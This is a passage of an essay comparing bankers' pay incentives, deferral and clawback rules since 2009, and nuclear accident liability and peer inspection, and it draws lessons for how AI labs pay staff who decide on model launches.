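By 2006 American bankers no longer had to make a second payment if their bank failed, so they could lose only their stake in it. James Cayne, chief executive of the investment bank Bear Stearns, had shares and options in it worth more than $1 billion. Richard Fuld, chief executive of Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, had about $910 million in his. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September.

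Two failures alone prove little, because other chiefs with large stakes may have run their banks well. A fair test has to include the banks that survived.

### Did banks do better when their chiefs had more to lose?

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) compared 95 US lenders and investment banks, using each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006. The median stake was worth $35.6 million, and a typical stake was about eight times the chief executive's pay for that year.

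The study measured how closely each chief's interests matched those of shareholders in two ways. The first was how much the chief would gain if the share price rose by 1%, which was about $468,000 for the median chief. The second was the chief's percentage of the company, counting options according to how far their value moves with the share price. The median was 1%, so a typical chief gained $10 for every $1,000 the bank made for its shareholders. The study then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, 2006 returns and other differences.

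Banks whose chiefs had larger stakes did no better, and they did worse when the stakes were measured in dollars. If one chief's stake was nearly five times as large as another's (say $100 million instead of $21 million), the bank with the larger stake had a return about 9.6 percentage points lower, and its profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital was about 10.5 points lower. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the investment banks, so Bear Stearns and Lehman do not account for it.

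It is less certain that large stakes did harm. Most of the results for percentage ownership also suggest harm, but many could easily be due to chance. A chief's dollar stake is roughly their percentage stake multiplied by the bank's market value, and the study already adjusts for market value, so the two measures should give almost the same answer. Since they don't, the finding of harm looks fragile. But neither measure gives any sign that a large stake protected a bank.

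Options and cash bonuses, which many people blamed for the crisis, did not predict worse results either after adjustment for other differences. The result for options is more surprising, because they can make their holder much bolder in the launch model. But only 12% of the options these chiefs had received before 2007 had an exercise price above the share price at the end of 2006, so most behaved almost like shares.

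Among the 80 bank chiefs whose trading Fahlenbrach and Stulz could follow, the average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales apart from those linked to exercising options, and the researchers found no chief who had hedged. They conclude that the chiefs probably took risks they thought shareholders would welcome, and did not expect those risks to turn out so badly.

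Aligning bank chiefs' interests with those of shareholders was unlikely to make them as cautious as the public needed, because people other than shareholders bear most of the harm. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention research suggesting that linking bankers' pay more closely to performance could make the financial system riskier.

The study also leaves out what the chiefs owned outside their banks, which matters because a risk-averse chief has less to fear from the bank's failure if much of their wealth is elsewhere.

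### What the executives had already taken out

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman took out of their firms between 2000 and 2008. Many people assumed that these executives had lost nearly everything when their firms collapsed, and some commentators argued that their pay therefore couldn't have encouraged the risks. The table gives the sums in millions of January 2009 dollars. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

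| | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman, top five | Cayne alone | Fuld alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 | 88 | 62 |
| Share and option sales, net of purchases | 1,106 | 850 | 289 | 461 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 | 388 | 523 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 | 360 | 301 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 | 28 | 222 |

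Both executive teams made large gains overall, while shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The executives had also lost huge fortunes on paper. Cayne's remaining shares were worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007, and he got $61 million for them after the rescue.

Cayne and Fuld are different cases, though commentators usually mention them together. Cayne gained only $28 million on this measure, and in 2008 he still held twice as many shares as he had sold since 2000. Fuld had sold more shares than he had left. The argument that taking money out early makes people reckless fits Cayne's four colleagues and Fuld much better than it fits Cayne.

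Bear Stearns and Lehman paid executives bonuses for results that didn't last. Bear Stearns' pay committee justified its bonuses for 2006 by citing record profits and a 37% rise in the share price. Lehman's committee still paid cash bonuses for 2007, partly on the grounds that the firm had kept its strong risk controls. Neither firm's pay rules required executives to return earlier bonuses after the collapse.

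Executives at both firms generally had to wait five years before they could sell a share award. But these executives had worked there for so long that another batch of old awards became free to sell every year, and both chiefs sold shares in every year from 2000 to 2007. They therefore always had a reason to care about the current share price. Long-serving staff at an AI lab would be in the same position under any fixed waiting period.

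### Misjudged risks or acceptable ones?

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat the two papers as support for rival explanations of the crisis. One is that bank chiefs misjudged the risk. The other, which they call the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis", is that pay led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

The second explanation could work even for someone who still had a great deal to lose. Suppose a bank chief has $900 million in shares and $10 million elsewhere, faces the choice in the launch model with no rival, and is risk-averse in the way described there. He goes ahead only if he thinks the chance of ruin is below about 8%. If he also has $500 million from earlier bonuses and share sales, ignoring tax, the limit rises to about 21%, because he would still be very rich if he lost the shares.

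The cash therefore changes his decision if he thinks the chance of ruin is 15%. If he thinks it is 2%, he goes ahead with or without the cash, and misjudgment explains his decision.

The obvious evidence that the chiefs misjudged the risk is that they kept their shares. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman did not see a collapse coming soon, since they would otherwise have sold everything they could in 2007. Keeping the shares shows that the chiefs did not know disaster was coming, but they could still have seen a serious risk and accepted it. In the launch model, shares are worth about 28% more on average after a launch despite a 15% chance of ruin, so a confident chief might keep them and hope.

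Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, and they say they have not shown that it affected any decision. They studied two failed firms without comparing them with surviving banks, whose executives may have sold shares just as heavily. The study of 95 banks includes survivors, but it looks at holdings at the end of 2006 and later trades, when executives had already made many of the decisions that ruined their banks. Neither study can show whether chiefs who took more money out in good years went on to run riskier banks.

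The two explanations call for different remedies. If executives took risks because they had already taken out enough money to bear the bank's collapse, banks could require them to hold their shares for longer. If they misjudged the risk, a longer holding period would only have increased their losses. Bebchuk and colleagues think banks should fix the incentive to take excessive risks in either case, because it could cause harm in future even if it did not in 2008.

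### Does high pay make a bank risky?

Bear Stearns and Lehman also paid their executives more than other financial firms of similar size, and so did Countrywide, a mortgage lender, and AIG, an insurer. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) argue in *Yesterday’s Heroes* that risk may have caused the high pay, though many people concluded that the high pay had caused the risk-taking.

They start from a standard model in which shareholders use a stake in the company to make a manager work hard. The manager dislikes risk, so total pay has to be

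T = u + c + ½γβ²σ²

Here u is what the manager could get elsewhere and c is the cost of the effort. The last term is compensation for risk, and it depends on how much the manager dislikes risk (γ), the manager's fraction of the company (β), and how widely the company's results vary (σ). If one company's results vary twice as widely as another's and both give their managers the same fraction, the first has to pay its manager four times as much for the risk.

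Cheng and colleagues found that riskier financial firms gave their top executives stakes about as large as safer firms did, even though a riskier company could save money by giving its managers a smaller stake. They think this is because riskier firms also tend to be more productive, so they gain more when a manager works hard.

To test whether pay led to risk or risk led to pay, they used data on 349 financial firms from 1992 to 2008 and adjusted pay for a firm's size and type of business. Then they compared it with the risk of the firm's shares in an earlier year, since this year's pay cannot have caused last year's risk. They measured risk partly by how strongly the share price moved with the whole stock market. A firm one standard deviation higher on this measure paid its executives 0.27 standard deviations more the next year. The link was almost as strong, at 0.23, when they used the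 firm's risk in the year it first listed, often long before the pay in question.

They also looked for signs that powerful managers had awarded themselves too much. Stronger takeover defences, which protect managers from being replaced, did not lead to higher pay. Large investors such as pension and mutual funds, which have the most influence over pay, also held larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms. Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* describes the bosses in this account as highly paid servants who did what shareholders wanted.

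This is good evidence that high pay is a poor sign of reckless managers. It's weaker evidence that pay had no effect on risk, because firms' pay practices last as long as their risky habits. In the same data, firms that paid unusually well one year usually did so the next. A firm that went public with aggressive traders and large rewards for profit might have kept both for decades, and each could have sustained the other.

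The result also makes the huge share awards at AI labs harder to interpret. A start-up that could become worthless has to promise more than Google does to attract the same researcher. A large award may therefore reflect the risk the researcher is taking, and does not by itself show that the lab wants its staff to gamble.

### Pensions and other debt-like pay

If shares failed to restrain bank chiefs, inside debt such as a large unsecured pension might have done better.

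*Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2007) began the research on how much of this inside debt executives hold. It studied the pensions of chief executives at 237 large companies. The yearly increase in the pension made up about 10% of a chief executive's total pay, and about 13% for those aged 61 to 65.

Several later studies support their finding that chiefs with more debt-like pay ran their firms more conservatively. Liu, Mauer and Zhang (2014) found that chiefs with more of this pay tended to build up cash, which makes a company safer for its lenders. Srivastav, Armitage and Hagendorff (2014) found that it limited the risks banks took at their lenders' expense.

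None of these patterns proves that the pensions caused the caution. As chiefs age, their pay shifts from shares towards pensions, and people may become more careful near retirement anyway. A steady company can promise a pension more credibly than one that might not exist in twenty years. A cautious board may also choose both a generous pension and a chief who avoids gambles. Researchers can adjust for age and for how risky a firm was in the past, but they cannot easily measure a board's attitude to risk.

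Wei and Yermack (2011) partly avoided this problem by studying how investors reacted when companies first disclosed their top executives' pensions. Bond prices rose and share prices fell. If a company fails, unsecured pensions compete with its bonds for the remaining assets, so large pensions would normally be bad news for bondholders. But bondholders seem to have expected the pensions to make executives more careful, and shareholders seem to have expected smaller gains as a result. This is better evidence than a comparison of cautious and reckless companies, but it measures what investors believed executives would do rather than what executives did.

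The New England evidence is stronger because changes in the law determined which bankers had more to lose. No comparable change determined the shareholdings of bank chiefs in 2006 or the pensions of the chiefs in these later studies. A convincing test of inside debt would need something similar, such as a legal change that suddenly secured some executives' pensions and left others exposed.

### A stake works only against a risk its holder sees

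The New England bankers with more to lose also admitted their losses sooner, which suggests that a large stake may make its holder look harder for danger. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that the bank chiefs in 2008 had stronger reasons than most people to understand the risks their banks were taking. Yet Fuld, who had some $900 million at stake and a large staff to help him assess those risks, still owned 10.8 million Lehman shares in the year it failed.

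The difference may be how easily a banker could see the danger. A New England banker who renewed a bad loan probably knew the borrower and could tell that the money was not coming back. In 2006 much of the danger was in securities built from many mortgages, and judging them required estimating how borrowers across the country would behave in a slump. Looking harder is less useful when a person relies on faulty sources and assumptions, and record profits give everyone a reason to trust them.

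An AI lab's executives are closer to Fuld's position, because they have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has not happened yet. A large stake can make them refuse a launch they think is too dangerous, but it will not stop one whose danger they have badly underestimated.

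## Deferred bonuses and clawbacks for bankers since 2009

Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman kept the bonuses they had received for profits that later vanished. After the crisis, governments tried to ensure that employers could withhold or take back part of each banker's bonus until the results of the banker's decisions were clearer. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, issued principles for bankers' pay. Britain introduced its own code in 2010 and later required longer waits than most other countries.

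### How the British rules work

The rules apply mainly to "material risk takers", employees whose work can significantly change how much risk a bank runs. This group includes senior managers, staff who can commit the bank to large loans or trades, and members of committees that can approve or veto a new product. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab would be the people who decide whether to release a model.

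Under the current PRA Rulebook, a bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a risk taker's bonus and at least 60% of anything above that. The deferral must last at least four years, with payments made no faster than in equal annual instalments. On a bonus of £1 million, the bank must therefore hold back £468,000 and can release at most £117,000 of it each year. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, and employees must promise not to hedge or insure against losing it. Small banks are exempt from deferral, as are risk takers who earn £660,000 or less and receive no more than 33% of that as a bonus.

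A bank should use malus, which cancels deferred pay, in at least three situations:

- there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a serious error;
- the bank or the employee's part of it suffers a sharp fall in financial performance;
- either of them suffers a serious failure of risk management.

Clawback, which takes back money already paid, is allowed on narrower grounds, and bad results alone are not enough. The regulator had planned to allow clawback for bad results but dropped the idea before the rules took effect for bonuses awarded from January 2015, according to Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014). A banker who did nothing wrong can therefore lose deferred pay when the bank does badly, but keeps any bonus already paid. Bonuses are subject to clawback for at least seven years after the award, and a bank can extend this to ten years for a senior manager if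 an investigation is under way.

The bank decides how much to cut. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects departments such as risk, legal and internal audit to supply evidence, and expects the bank to give the employee a chance to respond. During an investigation, the bank should freeze the employee's awards so that they cannot vest before it reaches a decision.

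The regulator also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of employees who did not cause a failure but knew about it, or should have known, and did not take adequate steps to report or deal with it. In the earlier example from an AI lab, an employee who spoke up risked losing $5 million of unvested shares, while one who kept quiet faced no penalty. Under the British guidance, an employee who keeps quiet can also lose money, but only if the failure comes to light and the bank works out who knew.

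Banks have to base the pay of staff who check other people's risks on how well they do that job, independently of the profits of the business they oversee. This requirement resembles Adam Scholl's proposal for risk evaluators at AI labs, but it is weaker, because a highly paid risk manager still receives half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments and so gains when the bank as a whole does well.

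Bankers could once escape malus by changing jobs, because new employers often replace the deferred bonuses that recruits give up. British rules now require the new bank to cut or recover that replacement if the old bank later finds wrongdoing. No similar rule applies when a researcher moves from one AI lab to another.

### How often senior managers lose money

These powers deter people only if banks use them. The Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed risk events after which a bank had cut somebody's deferred pay, and found that in 80% of them no senior manager had lost anything (*CP16/24*, 2024). Banks were already supposed to consider responsible managers for such cuts, as well as the people directly at fault.

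Some of those managers were no doubt blameless, and the figure covers only events where the bank cut somebody's pay. But senior managers are responsible for a bank's controls, so it is hard to believe they were blameless four times out of five. The regulator has since required banks to set criteria for holding managers responsible and to consider cutting their pay when the criteria are met. It also wants banks to consider cuts when nothing was lost, for example when staff broke risk limits but a hedge happened to protect the bank.

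In the launch model, weak enforcement removes most of a clawback's effect. Consider a risk-neutral manager who has no rival, holds $6 million in shares and has already been paid $6 million in bonuses. If the manager was certain to lose the bonuses after a ruinous launch, the limit would fall from 33% to 20%, as it does with an equal amount of deferred cash. If the chance of losing them was one in five, the limit would fall only to about 29%.

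Malus is also weak in a catastrophe. If the company is ruined, its deferred shares are already worthless, so cancelling them takes nothing more from the employee. Malus gives employees the most additional reason to be careful when the company survives the accident. Clawback could still reach money held outside the company, as double liability once did, but only if someone remains to demand it.

### The shorter waits of 2025

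Until October 2025, the PRA Rulebook required highly paid senior managers at British banks to wait three years for any of a deferred bonus and seven years for the last payment. Other highly paid risk takers waited five years for the last payment. The senior managers also had to keep any shares for up to a year after receiving them, so the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the October change as a cut from eight years to four.

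The table shows how much of a £1 million bonus a bank could still cancel if it deferred the minimum and paid in equal yearly instalments as soon as the rules allowed. The figures are calculated from the two sets of rules.

| Years after the award | Old rules, highly paid senior manager | Rules since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
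| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

Averaged over the seven years, the sum open to malus falls by about 60%, from £429,000 to £167,000.

The regulators had several reasons. Banks said the long wait made it hard to recruit from abroad and from other industries, including technology, and most other countries had shorter waits. Research by Bank of England staff (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) also suggested that when deferral became longer, banks raised the total pay of affected employees and gave them a larger share of it as salary. A bank cannot cancel a salary after a failure, so the shift to salary offset some of the effect of the longer deferral.

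About 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half within three, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025). The regulator therefore rejected a request to set the minimum deferral period at three years.

The 70% figure makes the new rules look better than they are. More than half of the problems came to light after three years, by which time a bank paying as fast as the rules allow has already paid out at least three-quarters of that year's deferred bonus. The figures also include only discovered problems. Those that take longer to emerge are more likely to be still hidden, so the true proportion found within four years is probably lower.

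A bank can also cut deferred bonuses from later years if the person still works there, and the clawback period is still at least seven years. But recovering money from someone who has spent it, or who contests the claim, is much harder than declining to pay it.

In November 2024, the regulator proposed that senior managers wait five years for their deferred bonuses and everyone else four. It called this difference "crucial in ensuring a clear link between seniority and accountability". Eleven months later, after twenty responses to its consultation, it set four years for everybody. It argued that clawback and the new rules on managers' responsibility would keep senior people accountable. The old seven-year period had been a compromise, since a parliamentary commission after the crisis had wanted banks to defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years.

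### Europe and the United States

The European Union uses the same basic tools, typically with bonuses deferred for three to five years, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Further relaxation of UK bankers’ remuneration rules* (2024). EU law allows a bank to cancel or recover all or part of a bonus, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA expectations regarding the application of malus to variable remuneration* (2013).

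The EU also caps a risk taker's bonus at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agree, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025). A cap reduces what a banker can gain from a gamble. If a cap halved a shareholder's gain from a successful launch in the launch model, the limit would fall from 33% to 20%. Britain opposed the cap from the start because it expected banks to raise salaries in response, and scrapped it in October 2023.

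The United States never finalized equivalent rules. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the crisis, required regulators to ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016. The 2016 version would have made the largest banks defer 60% of their top executives' annual bonuses for four years and keep the right to take bonuses back for seven years. Several agencies proposed it again in 2024, but neither the Federal Reserve nor the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, joined them. American banks therefore choose most of their own deferral and clawback terms, subject to the regulators' general guidance.

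The United States does have SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, which covers listed companies in every industry. Suppose an executive receives $3 million for meeting a profit target, and the company later has to correct its accounts. If the corrected profit would have earned only $1 million, the company must recover the other $2 million. The rule covers bonuses from the three financial years before the correction became necessary, and the company may not insure the executive against the loss.

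Under the SEC rule, executives have to repay even if they did nothing wrong, whereas clawback in Britain requires some connection between the individual and the problem. National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks* pointed out this difference while the SEC rule was still a proposal. The SEC rule avoids arguments about blame, but it applies to far fewer people and kinds of failure. It covers only executive officers, and only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes shares that vest simply because the executive stays with the company.

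If Anthropic released a dangerous model but reported its profits correctly, Rule 10D-1 would not require anyone to return pay. Even if the company had to correct its accounts, the engineers who trained the model would keep all their pay.

### Did the rules make banks safer?

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the British pay code of 2010 took effect. It measured how much each company added to the risk of a wider financial collapse and how badly such a collapse would hurt that company. Both measures rose for both groups, but less for the banks. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out.

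This is the most encouraging result for pay regulation since the crisis. Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016) reported that an earlier version of the research suggested the rules had made banks safer, with some drawbacks. But regulators were also making banks hold more capital in those years, and the other companies in the comparison faced no such requirement. Stronger capital rules could have produced much of the same difference even if bankers had behaved as before.

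It is also unclear whether the departures helped or harmed the banks. Banks may have lost capable people to jobs with fewer restrictions, but some of those who left may also have been the people most attracted to large, immediate bonuses, and a bank might be safer without them.

The EU's bonus cap looks less successful. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks made up for the lost bonuses with higher fixed pay, much as Britain had predicted. Executive turnover rose, mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks. The study found no reduction in the banks' risk-taking, though its evidence on risk is only suggestive.

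The CLS Blue Sky Blog goes further and reports that no empirical evidence shows pay restrictions to be necessary or sufficient for reducing bank risk. That is fair for the cap but a little too strong for the 2010 code, since Kleymenova and Tuna found a difference in the intended direction, even if pay may not explain all of it.

There is also evidence from ordinary American companies, many of which adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC required them. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) studied large listed companies and found that strong clawback provisions were associated with lower risk and more conservative investment and financing decisions. However, the companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, and a board that was becoming more cautious might have both adopted them and reduced risk.

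Managers can also respond to clawbacks by changing how they misbehave. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers inflated profits less by bending accounting estimates, such as the amount of money that customers will fail to pay, and more by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research to lower this year's costs. The total amount of profit inflation did not fall. Cutting research can harm a company more than an optimistic estimate does, but it never leads to a correction of the accounts, so it never triggers the clawback.

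If an AI lab's clawback depended on reported safety incidents, staff could likewise avoid losing money by reporting fewer of them.

### When pay depends on beating rivals

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of pay from everything else that happens at a bank. In a Bank of England working paper, *How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?*, Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka (2018) had volunteers choose between investments under different bonus schemes. People took less risk when the scheme capped their bonus or took money away after a bad result than when the bonus rose in proportion to the return. These restrictions reduced risk-taking less when the bonus depended on doing better than others.

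That makes sense, because someone who needs to finish ahead of the rest gains little from a safe, average result. The stakes in the experiment were far smaller than a banker's bonus, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Shareholders may want to pay managers for beating rivals because, when every bank does well in a boom, comparing a manager with competitors helps separate skill from luck. But Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes (2017) show in a theoretical model that such pay can push banks into the same investments. A manager who copies competitors is less likely to fall behind them, and when the shared investments fail, many banks get into trouble together. In the model, shareholders also respond to pay rules by redesigning contracts in ways that undo the intended reduction in risk.

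AI labs' share prices already depend heavily on whether investors think the labs are ahead, which creates this pressure even without a formal bonus for beating rivals. Any restriction on staff pay would have to counteract it.

### When deferral backfires

Longer deferral may not make people more careful, because a bank can adjust the rest of the contract. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) examines this with a model in which a bank pays a manager to put effort into controlling risk. Evidence about how well the manager did so arrives gradually, so waiting lets the bank base pay on better evidence, but the manager would rather have the money sooner.

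If the manager values money 10% less for each year of waiting (an invented rate), a promise of £100,000 in four years is worth about £66,000 today, and the same promise in ten years is worth about £35,000. The longer the wait, the more the bank has to pay to make the manager equally careful. Because its shareholders do not bear all the losses from a failure, they may decide to pay for less care.

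Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral reliably increases care only if the manager has good enough job offers elsewhere. The bank then has to raise the promised pay to keep the manager, and the larger sum at risk gives the manager more reason to be careful. Without such offers, the effect of moderate deferral depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. In the model, very long deferral always makes the manager less careful.

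Leading AI researchers have good offers elsewhere, which favours moderate deferral at the labs. But deferral works only if the extra pay that compensates employees for waiting is also at risk. British banks seem to have paid some of this compensation as extra salary, according to Sakalauskaite and Harris, and extra salary gives bankers no reason to control risk.

### Wells Fargo: large recoveries, made late

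In September 2016 Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, agreed to pay $185 million because its branch staff had opened accounts customers had not asked for. The bank had pressed staff hard to meet sales targets, and had fired about 5,300 of them over roughly five years for improper sales.

Later that month, a week after senators publicly questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, the board cancelled $41 million of his unvested shares. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, lost $19 million. In April 2017, after an internal investigation, the board took back another $28 million that Stumpf had already received and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's options. The two executives lost roughly $135 million between them, which shows that a board can recover large sums when it wants to.

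But the Los Angeles Times had reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the bank's investigators traced the bad practices to 2002. The large recoveries came only after the settlement had made the scandal national news. An executive deciding in 2012 whether to relax the sales targets had little reason to expect that the board would later take back this much money.

If Wells Fargo had deferred its bonuses for four years, an award made in early 2012 could have been fully paid by early 2016, several months before the settlement, and malus could no longer have reduced it. A seven-year clawback, as in the British rules, would have covered the award until early 2019, so in this case the clawback would have mattered more than the deferral.

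Rule 10D-1 would not have helped recover pay at Wells Fargo, because it applies only when a company restates its financial results. The unwanted customer accounts had earned the bank so little that it did not restate its profits, even though the harm to customers was enough to end Stumpf's career.

### Credit Suisse: bonuses that vanished with the bank

Credit Suisse came closer than most banks to paying its senior staff in inside debt. From early 2014 it gave them part of their deferred bonuses as "contingent capital awards". These earned interest like a bond, but would become worthless if the bank's capital fell too low or the Swiss regulator had to rescue it.

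The awards did not prevent serious mistakes. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had made huge bets through the bank, collapsed. A law firm's investigation found that staff and managers had repeatedly failed to act on clear signs of danger, but it found no fraud. Credit Suisse cut or recovered about $70 million of pay from 23 people, a little over 1% of the loss.

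Two years later, customers withdrew money from Credit Suisse so fast that the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to rescue it. UBS agreed to pay Credit Suisse's shareholders 3 billion Swiss francs. The regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, which also made the contingent awards worthless. Staff therefore lost all of this debt-like pay while their ordinary shares still had some value, although bondholders are normally paid before shareholders. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the bond write-off unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal.

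Holders of the awards lost money, as the designers had intended, but Credit Suisse still failed. That does not show the awards had no effect, because nobody can observe how the bank would have behaved without them. One failed bank is as weak a test as Bear Stearns and Lehman were.

The awards may have been too small a part of what senior staff owned and earned. In the launch model, adding debt-like pay worth a tenth of a risk-neutral employee's shares lowers the limit only from 33% to 31%. The awards also went to senior staff across the bank, most of whom had no say over Archegos. A banker in another department could lose the whole award because of Archegos without ever having heard of it. The people who did handle the client had failed to act on warnings they already had.

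## Nuclear power: accident liability, bonuses and plant safety

Under American law, after a large accident at one nuclear plant, the companies that own every other large reactor in the country must help pay for the damage, up to a fixed limit. Their position is similar to that of Credit Suisse staff, who could lose deferred pay because of Archegos even if they had never heard of it.

### Who pays after an accident

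The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to help start a commercial nuclear industry, provides two layers of cover for harm to the public. Each plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers sell. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with a possible 5% surcharge. Together, the two layers cover about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would have to approve any payment beyond that, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

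The table shows who would pay if an accident at one reactor caused $100 billion of harm to the public. That figure is hypothetical, but media reports put the damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan above $90 billion.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's liability insurer | $0.5 billion |
| The owner of the reactor that failed | $0.17 billion |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion |
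| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $83.7 billion |

So the owner of a single reactor pays the same $166 million towards the public's losses whether the accident happens at its own plant or at another company's. This gives it a reason to care how other companies run their reactors, but very little extra reason to run its own carefully, because its contribution is less than 0.2% of the harm. It could also spread the payment over nearly seven years, since the law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor each year.

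An accident at its own plant would also destroy the reactor and the income from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for making the reactor safe and cleaning up. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this cover. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports a rating agency's view that NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. The power companies therefore share the cost of damage inside each other's plants as well as outside them.

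Reactor owners have never had to pay the shared charge for harm to the public. The most expensive accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the liability insurers about $71 million, far below the limit of the first layer of insurance.

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that it compensates victims more reliably, and perhaps sooner, than ordinary lawsuits would. The critics are right about incentives, since harm above $16.3 billion costs the owners nothing more. But removing the cap would change less than they hope, because a company can't pay more than it has (the judgment-proof problem). Japanese law sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, yet Fukushima's owner, Tepco, could not pay for the accident without state help. Japan's Board of Audit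 estimated in November 2026 that the government would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and about 15 years later if Tepco's share price stayed where it was (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026).

After a severe release of radiation, American reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences. In other cases, courts disagree about whether a company that obeyed the federal safety rules can be liable. Federal appeal courts in three regions protect such companies, while a fourth lets victims sue under stricter state-law standards. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). Where obeying the rules is a complete defence, the threat of a lawsuit gives owners no reason to do more than the rules require.

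### Inspectors from other plants

After the Three Mile Island accident, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own industry. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes it as a not-for-profit corporation meant to promote the highest levels of safety and reliability. INPO has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). An inspection team can therefore include people who run a similar reactor.

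Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island led plant owners to realise that the Price-Anderson Act had in effect made them each other's insurers, so they sent experienced operators to look for trouble at every plant. No law or government order required this.

The shared charge is probably too small to explain this by itself. Suppose, using invented odds, that INPO's inspections halve the yearly chance of a huge accident somewhere in the country from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The owner of one reactor then saves an average of $166,000 a year, and all the owners together save about $16 million. That is roughly $44,000 for each of the 360 people working at INPO, which would hardly cover their salaries.

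Owners have more to lose from the public's reaction to an accident than from the Price-Anderson charge. After Fukushima, every reactor in Japan shut down for a time, including those the tsunami had not touched. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour (an assumed price) earns about $1 million a day, so a year's closure would cost its owner $350 million in sales, more than twice that charge. An AI lab might also lose a great deal if a rival's disaster led governments to restrict the whole industry. But the power companies of 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI labs cannot do this as easily.

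INPO also rates the plants it inspects. People in the industry report that better ratings bring lower insurance premiums and, at some companies, larger executive bonuses. There is little evidence that these financial incentives make plants safer. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants where more money depended on the rating later had fewer accidents.

Differences in liability premiums look too small to matter much. The average plant pays about $1.5 million a year for its liability cover. Under an older version of the insurers' formula, a good safety record could cut a plant's premium by up to 20%, and a bad one could raise it by up to 30%. Applied to today's average, the worst plants would pay $750,000 a year more than the best, which is less than a large reactor earns in a day. Losing insurance altogether would be a much stronger threat. Devanney says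 it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that refused INPO's inspections, and a plant is not allowed to run without insurance.

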